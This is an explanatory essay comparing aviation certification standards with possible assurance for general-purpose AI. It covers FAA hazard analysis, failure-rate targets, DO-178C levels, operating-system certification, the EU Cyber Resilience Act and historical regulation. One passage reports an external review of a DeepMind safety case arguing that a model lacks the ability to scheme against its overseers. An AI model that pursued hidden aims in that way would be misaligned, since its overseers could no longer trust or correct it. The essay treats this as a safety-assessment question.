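# Is certification-grade assurance the right benchmark for general-purpose AI?

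## What does certification-grade assurance require?

Certification-grade assurance is the level of evidence that regulators demand before allowing the use of a system whose failure could kill many people, such as an airliner's flight controls or a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Certification is a formal decision by an official or independent body that a system meets a stated standard and may enter service.

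Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as mainly very large neural networks that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model can summarise a contract, write software for a bank and answer a patient's question about a drug, though the company that trained it chose none of those uses in particular. It resembles electricity and the internet, which count as general-purpose technologies because most of the economy relies on them for purposes their makers never fixed. Some people argue that frontier AI could cause deaths on the scale of an air disaster or well beyond it, and should therefore meet the aircraft standard before anyone uses it. Others reply that this is unfair because operating systems, the internet and electricity never had to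 meet that standard.

Aviation demands more than testing, which on its own could never demonstrate failure rates as low as regulators ask for. Much of the work of assurance is deciding what could go wrong with a particular machine in a particular setting, and what would count as preventing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when a large system fails, the press and the public tend to complain that it wasn't tested enough.

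### How an autopilot wins approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, judging their onboard systems by criteria that date from 1970. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the binding rule that most recently revised those criteria. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers may propose another. The FAA certifies whole airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because code that is harmless in one aircraft may be deadly in another.

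Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, simplify the process to eight steps and use an autopilot as their example. Engineers first describe the autopilot's environment: the airplane it will steer, the airplane's aerodynamics, the weather, the people and other systems it will deal with, and the sensors that feed it, including how each sensor can fail and how often. The people are trained pilots, unlike the users of a product for the general public. Engineers then write the system requirements, which specify what the autopilot must do to the airplane, such as hold its altitude within a certain range, but not how it will do it.

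The next step is hazard analysis, in which engineers look for circumstances where that environment and those requirements could together lead to harm, such as the autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. One common technique is to take each output and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. The FAA expects the manufacturer to grade the severity of every failure it finds, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather, and whether the crew would notice in time to act. The FAA does not class automatic flight systems as required equipment, but it warns that their failures can range from major to catastrophic.

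Engineers then derive safety requirements from the hazards, which limit what the autopilot may do and how often it may fail. The worst failures must be so unlikely that engineers expect none in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of the type, and no single fault may cause one. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the validation of these requirements as a separate step, in which engineers must establish that together they eliminate or reduce every hazard on the list. The list tends to grow during this work. If engineers add a fire suppression system to deal with the danger of fire in the electronics bay, they must then consider what happens when that system fails. They repeat the process until the list stops changing.

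Designers write the system specification, which describes how the autopilot will work, only after this. A designer who finds a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and a safety requirement, which reopens the validation. Then the developers build the system, and verifiers check that both the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the verifiers' methods are fairly elementary and consist mostly of code review, automated analysis of the source code, and testing, with very little mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. Verifiers must be more independent of the developers when the function is more dangerous. For autopilots, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) treats performance in normal, rare and non-normal conditions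 separately, has a separate heading for icing, and covers how pilots disengage or override the system.

The last of the eight steps is the assurance case, which sets out claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. It is meant to show that this manufacturer's work on the other seven steps for this aircraft is enough to support the top-level claim that the aircraft is safe. Outsiders can challenge the case, and the authority relies on it when deciding whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

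Oversight continues after that decision. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators examine them, and the FAA can order corrections across the fleet or, in extreme cases, ground it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this part of why confidence in aviation is reasonable, since even a minor failure in service may reveal a hazard that the original analysis missed.

### Where the process has gone wrong

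Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace all modern aircraft failures to problems in validating requirements, often caused by a poor description of the environment, an incomplete hazard analysis, or wider failings in the organisations involved.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed fatally in 2018 and 2019 and was grounded by the FAA in 2019 and 2020. Its automatic MCAS function could push the nose down in response to a sensor measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. In their account, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor of this kind. On this reading, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. The principle that no single fault may cause a catastrophe was already decades old, but engineers can apply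 it only to faults whose consequences they have recognised.

The general claim deserves some caution, because Bloomfield and Rushby offer it as a summary of the industry's experience, without a table of accidents to support it, and "wrong requirements" can cover almost any oversight about the outside world. Other evidence does point the same way. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has come from a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. To explain why it needed its 2024 rule, the FAA cited accidents and incidents that arose partly because existing design standards did too little about latent failures, meaning failures that nobody detects when they happen. An airplane could satisfy the old rules even if it had a hidden fault that would cause a disaster when combined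 with a second one.

Aviation's method has the best record at checking a product against a written specification. It has been less reliable at foreseeing hazards and writing good requirements, work for which Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no substitute for human skill and experience. Applying the aircraft standard to AI would mean adopting both parts of this method.

### How rarely it fails, and how sure anyone is

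An assurance case should deliver two judgments. The first is how rarely the system fails dangerously, which engineers may express as a number, such as a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. The second is how confident the assessor is in that number. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the failure rate comes from reliability analysis, and the confidence comes from expert judgment and related techniques.

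Since both can take the form of a probability, people easily run them together. Barrett and colleagues offer the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If the forecaster's past predictions of sun have failed one time in twenty, the honest statement is "sunny, and I am 95% confident". The forecast is about the sky, and the 95% is about the forecaster's methods. In their notation, the belief that a deployed system will be safe depends on two quantities:

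P(deployed system is safe) = f(P_c, P_conf)

Here P_c is the probability that the system is safe as the claim defines it, and P_conf is the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. A developer can trade one against the other. It can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, which is very strong and probably rests on a weaker argument. Or it can make the more modest claim that the chance of damage above a given sum is at most some percentage, which may be easier to defend.

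A low claimed failure rate means little without high confidence in the claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails dangerously once in a billion hours. Suppose also that if the argument for that rate is flawed, the true rate is once in 100,000 hours. The average over the two possibilities is 0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵, or about five failures in ten million hours. That is about 500 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is flawed.

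Engineers can also make a system safer without gaining much confidence in how safe it is. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways of strengthening a doubtful component. One is to add a second, independently developed version and compare the results. This almost certainly makes the system safer, but nobody can say by how much, because the two versions may fail on the same inputs. The other is to add a monitor that checks the component's output as it runs and is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. Where checking an answer is easier than producing it, the monitor improves both the system's safety and confidence in it.

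### One failure in a billion flight hours

The FAA calls an aircraft failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the total operating life of all airplanes of the type. Its average probability per flight hour must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less, which is the best-known number in aircraft certification.

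The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a combined target for all system-related catastrophes of 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking every hazard against a combined total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure applies to a single failure condition, not to the airplane's overall crash rate, and the FAA says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals.

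An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years would have about one chance in 13,000 of ever having a particular catastrophic failure that occurred at exactly the permitted rate of one in a billion per flight hour. The chance is much higher across a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the airplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, which is 150 million to 1.5 billion hours in the air. At the permitted rate, such a failure would be expected between 0.15 and 1.5 times over the whole life of the type. One in a billion per hour is therefore roughly the rate that "not in the life of the fleet" implies for a large fleet. A less widely used machine could meet the same verbal standard with a higher failure rate.

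If an airplane had a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each as probable as the limit allows, system failures could be expected to cause about fifteen disasters even in the smaller of those fleets. Because the number alone would be a poor safeguard, the FAA has other requirements. It normally rejects a design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. A manufacturer also may not rely on a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency acknowledges that component failure data are seldom precise, and for the two strictest limits it may accept a result within a factor of three. It has kept the Concorde values because, combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, they have continued to produce acceptable safety in service.

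### Grades of rigour

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, but not software errors, which are present from the start and have no established failure rate. For complex systems that cannot be tested in every state, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, meaning planned and documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How much of this work a manufacturer must do depends on how severe the consequences of a failure could be.

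Many industries write this principle into their standards as a scale. A safety integrity level sets how rigorous development and evidence must be, based on the harm a failure could do. The term comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Car makers have their own version in ISO 26262. DO-178C, the current edition of the aircraft software standard DO-178, has five levels, from A down to E. The table lists the FAA's severity classes and probability limits beside the DO-178C levels. The counts of objectives, which are the separate things a developer must show, come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The examples come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous edition.

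| Severity of failure | Effect on people on board | Limit per flight hour | Software level and example | Objectives (of which independently checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A: fly-by-wire controls | 71 (33) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million | B: fuel management | 69 (21) |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C: radio contact with air traffic control | 62 (8) |
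| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000, no calculation needed | D: flight data recorder | 26 (5) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E: passenger entertainment | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number that someone other than the developer must check increases fourfold. The extra rigour at the top of the scale therefore consists largely of independent checking.

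The FAA also matches the depth of the safety analysis to the severity of the possible failure. For an entertainment system, the manufacturer needs to show little more than that a fault cannot disturb anything important. For a major failure condition, it is usually enough to show that the system is similar to one already in use on other aircraft with a satisfactory record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions require a detailed and normally quantitative analysis, although the FAA may accept engineering judgment alone if the installation is very simple and conventional.

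Even on a single airplane, most equipment does not have to meet the billion-hour standard. Designers separate the few functions whose failure could kill people from the many whose failure could not, so that only a small, simple part of the system needs the most expensive assurance. AdaCore notes that components may have different assurance levels only if the developer can demonstrate that they do not interfere with one another.

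Bloomfield and Rushby loosely associate the highest assurance grade with a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹, and the lower levels of DO-178C and IEC 61508 with rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, though they call the whole allocation speculative. They are more confident that a team that builds good everyday software cannot reach the highest grade by trying harder or picking the best of its usual practices, because critical systems require different methods of development and justification. On that view, asking for certification-grade assurance means asking developers to build differently, and the cost of doing so is one reason industries reserve it for so few functions.

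### Certification, assurance and the safety case

Certification, assurance and safety cases are different things, though people arguing about AI often treat them as one demand. A safety case is an argument, organised into claims and backed by evidence, for regarding a system as safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument applied to properties in general. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as the grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do what it should without unacceptable risk, and the assurance case as the document containing the argument for it. In *DesCert* (2022), which covers the design of software for certification, reviewers examine and challenge the case, and if they find no flaws, the software can proceed to certification with confidence.

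The safety case format does not determine how good the evidence must be. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a cut-down version is enough for the resilience of household devices such as fridges, while a safety-critical system needs a far more demanding one. Google DeepMind, for example, produced a safety case arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against the wishes of the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind described its evaluations in detail but did not link them to specific safety requirements or confidence targets. The reviewers had no numerical risk target against which to judge the requirements. They also had no formal basis for saying how rigorous the case should be, because the system had not been classified by how critical it was.

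In aviation or car making, a developer can take that level from the standard. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C or ISO 26262, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough. Choosing what level of risk to accept is also more than a technical decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political one that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

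The three can occur separately. A company may have excellent grounds for confidence in a product that no authority has certified, and an authority may certify a product against a very modest standard. People can want AI developers to write safety cases without asking for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. They can also think that figure absurd for a chatbot and still believe that an outside body, rather than the developer, should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

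## Were operating systems, the internet and electricity really never certified?

The objection that general-purpose technologies never had to meet the aircraft standard is partly true. No government has demanded proof that Windows, the internet or the electricity supply would fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours before the public could use it. But regulators, insurers and independent laboratories have certified many things built with these technologies, and a few operating systems have met the aircraft standard. From December 2027 the European Union will also set security conditions for the sale of general-purpose operating systems.

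### Consumer operating systems and their licences

Companies sold consumer operating systems without evidence of safety, under licences that left most of the risk with the buyer. In its licence terms for Windows, Microsoft (2024) warrants only that the software will perform substantially as the accompanying materials describe. The warranty lasts a year if the customer bought the software from Microsoft, and 90 days if it came from a computer maker. The terms exclude all implied warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose. If local law still allows a customer to recover damages, the terms cap damages at the price of the software, or $50 if it was free.

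Some licences also exclude specific dangerous uses. An Apple licence in the contract database Law Insider excludes use in nuclear facilities, aircraft navigation, air traffic control, life-support machines and any other equipment in which a software failure could lead to death. *macOS Software License Agreement (Monterey)*, a plain-language summary on Apple's discussion forum, lists similar exclusions for a recent version of macOS. A comparable Oracle notice requires customers who use its products in dangerous applications to provide the fail-safes, backups and redundancy themselves.

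These clauses move the burden of proof to whoever builds the dangerous product. A company that puts a desktop operating system inside a heart monitor must show that the monitor is safe, including any software the company did not write. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on this for medical devices in 1999. The computer scientist Arkoudas points out in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* that the United States regulates critical software industry by industry, with separate agencies for reactors, aircraft and medical devices.

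### Security certificates for Windows

Windows has certificates, but they cover security, not safety. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, an approved laboratory checks a product against a written list of threats and protective functions, and a government body issues the certificate. The scheme's traditional grades, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, so a higher grade does not necessarily mean more protection.

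Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, with an added requirement for handling flaws. EAL4 is roughly the highest grade a vendor can expect an existing commercial product to reach without a redesign. Microsoft had a commercial reason to apply, because from July 2002 US policy required evaluated products for many security functions in national security systems. Later versions of Windows were also evaluated, though Microsoft never needed a certificate to sell Windows to the public.

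Windows 2000 earned its security certificate under the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a set of US National Security Agency requirements that assumes cooperative users, competent administrators and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. Ten months after certification, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. An earlier evaluation was narrower still. In 1995 the US government gave Windows NT 3.5 a security rating called C2, but only for a computer with no network connection.

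A Common Criteria certificate shows that Windows has been certified, but it gives little support to the idea that Windows has met something like the aircraft standard. The evaluators did not estimate how often the system would fail or consider what a failure might do to a patient or a passenger.

### Operating systems built for aircraft

Airliners use operating systems that suppliers designed for certification from the start. The central computers of the Boeing 787, for example, run VxWorks 653, which gives each program a fixed share of memory and processor time. A faulty program therefore cannot take either from another, so functions with different DO-178 levels can share a computer.

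The FAA never certifies software separately, so the supplier assembles the DO-178 evidence and the aircraft manufacturer submits it with the case for the whole airplane. FAA guidance from 2004 allows a supplier to reuse accepted evidence on another aircraft, but that aircraft's manufacturer must still show that the software suits its system.

One of these products, INTEGRITY-178B, has also reached a very high security grade. Green Hills Software makes this operating system for military and civil aircraft, and in 2008 it received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL6 with additions, for use against determined and well-funded attackers. Its core has thousands of lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Windows, so engineers can examine it almost exhaustively. Some operating systems have therefore met the strictest standards, but they were small and had a narrow job.

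### Linux for cars

A version of Linux for cars comes closer to being a general-purpose operating system with a safety certificate. Linux runs on phones, supercomputers and most web servers. In May 2025 Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses, announced that the functional safety firm exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, at level ASIL B. The standard's safety integrity levels, called ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest. *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, gives the control of brake lights as an example of a level B function.

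The certificate covers the software as a safety element out of context, a component certified against assumed uses. When a supplier does not know which car its product will go into, it writes down what it expects the car to need from the product, what hardware will surround it and how customers will configure it. The certificate is valid only where those assumptions hold. Red Hat lists these "Assumptions of Use" in a safety guidance document for its customers. As a hypothetical example, such a document might assume that a separate chip will restart the processor if the operating system stops responding. A carmaker without that chip in its design could not rely on the certificate for functions that depend on the chip.

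Much of the work therefore remains for hardware vendors and carmakers. According to *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications*, from CentOS, the open-source project in which Red Hat develops its Linux products, hardware vendors must certify their own hardware out of context. The carmaker must then certify its implementation of the operating system on that hardware in its car. It must identify the vehicle's hazards, show that the assumptions are true there, and show that the finished system meets its safety goals. The first hardware covered was a single Renesas platform, with a Qualcomm device to follow. Red Hat advertises the system for driver assistance, dashboards and entertainment, and promises that a fault in the entertainment or navigation software cannot compromise essential safety functions.

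Getting this far took Red Hat about four years, partly because Linux had no specification of the kind that certifiers expect. Developers normally trace each requirement through the design and code to a test result, to confirm that every requirement is met and that the software contains no undocumented functions. Before the certificate was issued, CentOS acknowledged that the open-source process behind the software complied with no current safety standard. Red Hat relied on a part of ISO 26262 for qualifying existing software components, and on a 2024 supplement for software not originally developed to the standard.

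Red Hat used the Linux manual pages, the reference entries that describe what each function does, as the specification. Shape of Code reports that Red Hat's engineers extracted requirements from these pages and wrote tests for them, but that traceability seemed not to be done yet. The source code could not have been the specification, because it defines what a program does, not what it is supposed to do. The manual pages at least have a consistent structure, and their maintainers intend to keep them up to date.

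The blog also estimates how much testing this would take. It assumes about 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional settings, each needing one test of correct use and one of incorrect use:

(2,000 + 10,000) × 2 = 24,000 test files

A test suite for C compilers had about 1,000 tests in 1990, so the blogger thought 24,000 was low for a large operating system. Testing combinations of settings would require at least ten times as many individual tests. But a version for cars probably leaves out many optional features, which would reduce the work considerably.

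An engineer who commented on the post, and who had worked on a safety-certified program of about 10,000 lines, was much harsher and called ASIL B Linux "a joke". The engineer asked how Red Hat had applied strict coding rules to so much existing code, tested all of it, and defined a safe state for the system to enter after a failure. The blogger replied that companies tend to start at the lower safety levels and improve under competition, and that any safety-critical kernel would probably be a small subset of the full one. Neither had inside knowledge of the project, and the engineer conceded that the suspicions might be unfounded. Jonathan Moore, a director at exida, said the product more than met the standard's process requirements, but exida had also spent several years helping Red Hat develop the approach.

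ASIL B is two levels below the top of the car industry's scale. The certificate is good evidence that a large existing program can qualify for moderately dangerous uses when its supplier restricts the configuration and states its assumptions. It is much weaker evidence that the same method would satisfy an aircraft regulator.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has now gone further and regulated the general-purpose product itself. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to almost all commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it lists operating systems among its "important products". Springlex's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) reproduces the later rules that define each category, and the definition of operating systems expressly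 includes general-purpose ones. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

The duty to report product flaws that attackers are exploiting already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

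How a manufacturer must demonstrate compliance depends on the product's category:

| Category | Examples | Ways to demonstrate compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most digital products | Self-assessment is enough |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, routers | Self-assessment if the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards or specifications or a suitable EU certification scheme; otherwise assessment by an outside body |
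| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | Assessment by an outside body, or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An EU cybersecurity certificate where the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

Outside assessment can take two forms. In an EU-type examination, an independent body examines the product's design and samples of it, and the manufacturer then ensures that what it sells matches the approved type. In full quality assurance, the independent body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, testing and maintaining its products. Makers of open-source products on the important list may assess themselves even without recognised standards, provided they publish their technical documentation, so a company selling a Linux distribution could have an easier route than Microsoft.

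Microsoft's choice depends on standards that the EU has not finished. The European standards body ETSI proposed 17 drafts in August 2026, including one for operating systems (Poireault, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, 2026). A standard gives manufacturers a legal presumption of compliance only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. None of the 17 had been cited as of 11 November, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026). A week later the first supporting standard was out, but it contains only general principles (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The Commission also plans to let certificates from the EU's version of the Common Criteria count as evidence of compliance, according to the timeline in its *Cyber Resilience Act*.

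The Act requires security measures but sets no failure rate. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect data, limit the damage from an incident, and supply security updates throughout a support period. ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), an interim draft from April, groups its technical requirements under 21 headings, including memory errors, encryption, access control and secure deletion. It also describes 16 uses, ranging from a system for learning and research to a data-centre server with many untrusted users, with a separate list of required protections for each. The version that went out for public comment, EVS's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, covers phones, personal computers, servers and embedded devices, and states that use of the standard is voluntary.

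The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products because separate EU laws cover them. The EU also leaves safety risks unrelated to cybersecurity to other legislation. An operating system can therefore comply fully with the Act without any assessment of how often it crashes.

The Commission proposed the Act in 2022, after a series of costly attacks. It cited the WannaCry worm of 2017, which exploited a flaw in Windows and hit about 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

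### Steam boilers

Steam power spread through transport and industry in the nineteenth century much as electricity did later, and its boilers killed thousands of people. Robert Fulton began running a commercial steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807, but the United States had no federal steamboat safety law until July 1838. Less than three months earlier, the boilers of the *Moselle* had exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 160 people. The 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors almost no technical criteria, and explosions continued. In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law with pressure tests, limits on working pressure, and licences for pilots and engineers.

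The stricter law did not prevent the worst explosion. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing well over a thousand people, many of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. An inspector had approved the boat that month. A mechanic had since hastily patched a leaking boiler, and the boat was carrying more than five times as many people as its certificate allowed.

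Regulation of boilers on land came later. On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts enacted a boiler safety law in 1907, after a second factory explosion in the state. Other states began to write different rules, which caused difficulties for manufacturers, and in 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee to draft a common code. The first edition is dated 1914, and states and cities gradually gave it legal force.

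The code specified materials, construction methods and a large margin of strength. It did not require engineers to calculate the probability of an explosion. The rules covered the pressure vessel but did not restrict how people used the steam.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in September 1882. Fire insurers were already writing rules for electric lighting around then, because they had to pay when bad wiring burned down a mill or a theatre. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died on the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a lunchtime crowd, and within months the city was cutting down dangerous lines.

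The 1893 world's fair in Chicago had so much electric lighting that insurers sent an electrical inspector, William Henry Merrill, to examine it. Merrill stayed in Chicago and in 1894 opened a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. By the mid-1890s the United States had several competing wiring codes, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on the first National Electrical Code. Underwriters Laboratories was a private body, but insurers and local authorities gave its approval practical force. US workplace safety rules now require an accredited laboratory's approval for much of the electrical equipment that employers use.

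Wires, fittings and appliances were therefore subject to certification within about fifteen years of the first public electricity supply. The laboratory tested samples for the risk of fire and shock, and nobody had to foresee every use a household might find for a socket.

The grid took far longer to get binding reliability standards. After a blackout in November 1965 cut off about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, power companies formed a council to write standards, but compliance was voluntary. On 14 August 2003 another blackout affected about 50 million people. Investigators found that an Ohio company had let trees grow into its lines, that its alarm software had failed without the operators noticing, and that several organisations had violated the voluntary standards. Congress authorised binding standards in 2005, and the first took effect in June 2007,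 125 years after Pearl Street opened.

### The internet

The internet fits the "never certified" description best. Its central protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, are public, and anyone may implement them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains most of them, gives its highest status only to protocols that have been used widely and successfully and have at least two independent implementations that work together. These requirements test whether a protocol works in practice, but the Task Force does not inspect products or license networks, and it cannot stop anyone from connecting a faulty program.

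The first widespread failure did not change this. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. The US government responded by funding a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate help in future emergencies. In 1997 the Clinton administration made light regulation its formal policy for electronic commerce. Arkoudas credits that policy and a law limiting websites' liability for what their users post with allowing the internet to flourish. This is plausible, though nobody can compare the result with a more heavily regulated internet.

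Some internet equipment did need approval. From the late 1970s, US rules required registration of devices that plugged into the telephone network, which later included internet modems. The rules were meant to protect the network and its workers from electrical harm. The Cyber Resilience Act will be the first EU law to set general security conditions for routers, modems and browsers.

### The CrowdStrike outage

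Unlike a boiler explosion, a fault in shared software can disable millions of machines at once. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches for attacks from inside the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can halt the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file describing new patterns of suspicious behaviour. Windows computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, it had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

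CrowdStrike's own investigation traced the crash to a new file that used 21 input values. The program reading it supplied only 20, so it tried to read a value that did not exist. Earlier files and the tests had made the program ignore the last value. A separate checking tool also contained an error and passed the file. CrowdStrike then released the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first.

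Airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals stopped work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospital networks they examined. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, but almost all were working again within ten days.

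The outage grounded aircraft but did not endanger any in flight. Airlines used Windows for jobs such as check-in and crew scheduling, while flight controls ran on separate, certified systems. Hospitals had less separation between ordinary office computers and patient care, and the disruption could plausibly have harmed someone, although nobody has established how many people it harmed.

Certification did exist in a limited form. Falcon's kernel driver had passed Microsoft's testing programme for Windows drivers, but the files CrowdStrike sent out several times a day did not go through it. The Cyber Resilience Act might not close this gap. It will require regular security testing of antivirus software, but it will also require manufacturers to deliver security updates without delay, automatically where applicable. An update that only reduces security risk does not normally count as a substantial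 modification, so it would not trigger a new assessment. Fast updates are a sensible defence against attackers, but they also allow one mistake to reach millions of machines before anyone can react.

### Rules after accidents

In most of these cases, authorities or insurers demanded evidence for dangerous uses and components but left the underlying technology largely free of such requirements. Anyone could buy an operating system, but an aircraft manufacturer had to show that the one in its flight computers was fit for the purpose. Householders could use electricity as they wished, but their wiring had to meet the code. Over time, some requirements have come to cover the underlying technology itself, including the EU's rules for operating systems and the binding standards for the US grid.

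The rules usually came after the harm, often decades after the technology. Federal steamboat law came 31 years after Fulton's steamboat service began. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties will take effect 42 years after the first version of Windows went on sale. Delay was possible because society could recover from the harm, even though people died. An exploding boiler destroyed one boat or factory, investigators could study the wreckage, and engineers could build the next boiler differently. After CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, technicians could fix them by deleting the file that caused the crash.

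That history does not show that governments were wise to wait. Passengers on the early steamboats would have been safer if Congress had acted sooner, and at least some of the rules relied on engineering knowledge that was available before the laws were passed. Civil nuclear power is an important exception to the pattern. The United States required licences for commercial reactors in 1954, nine years after the bombing of Hiroshima and three years before its first full-scale civilian nuclear power station began operating.

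## Why do some people call the safety-critical standard unfair to AI?

The historical argument is only one reason for calling the aircraft standard unfair. Several critics think the standard would be wrong for a general-purpose model even if governments had certified every boiler and operating system from the start. The best known are the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team; Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai; and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

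These critics all accept some regulation of AI, but they think strict standards should apply to products such as medical devices and aircraft, and that regulators should leave the underlying model largely alone. Ng wants safe medical devices and self-driving cars, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of aviation regulators who hold AI to the same standards as other equipment. The critics' case has four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

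### 1. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every use

The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes a technology, such as the electric motor, from an application, such as a blender or an electric car. An engineer can list the ways a blender might hurt someone, and a regulator can write rules about them. Nobody could write that list for motors in general, because it would have to cover everything anyone might attach to one.

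President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them, which Ng compares to regulating motors by horsepower. He concedes that a 100-horsepower car motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower blender motor, but says either could drive a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory.

Ng used the motor example again in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter opposing a California bill called SB 1047. By his reading, the bill could have made developers liable if someone used their models to cause great harm, such as $500 million in damage. If a law held motor makers liable for every harmful use of a motor, he argues, they would close or make motors too small for most purposes, and blenders and dialysis machines would disappear along with guided bombs. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

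Howard makes the same point about software. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he writes that the creator of a model cannot rule out harmful uses, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. He argues that if the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

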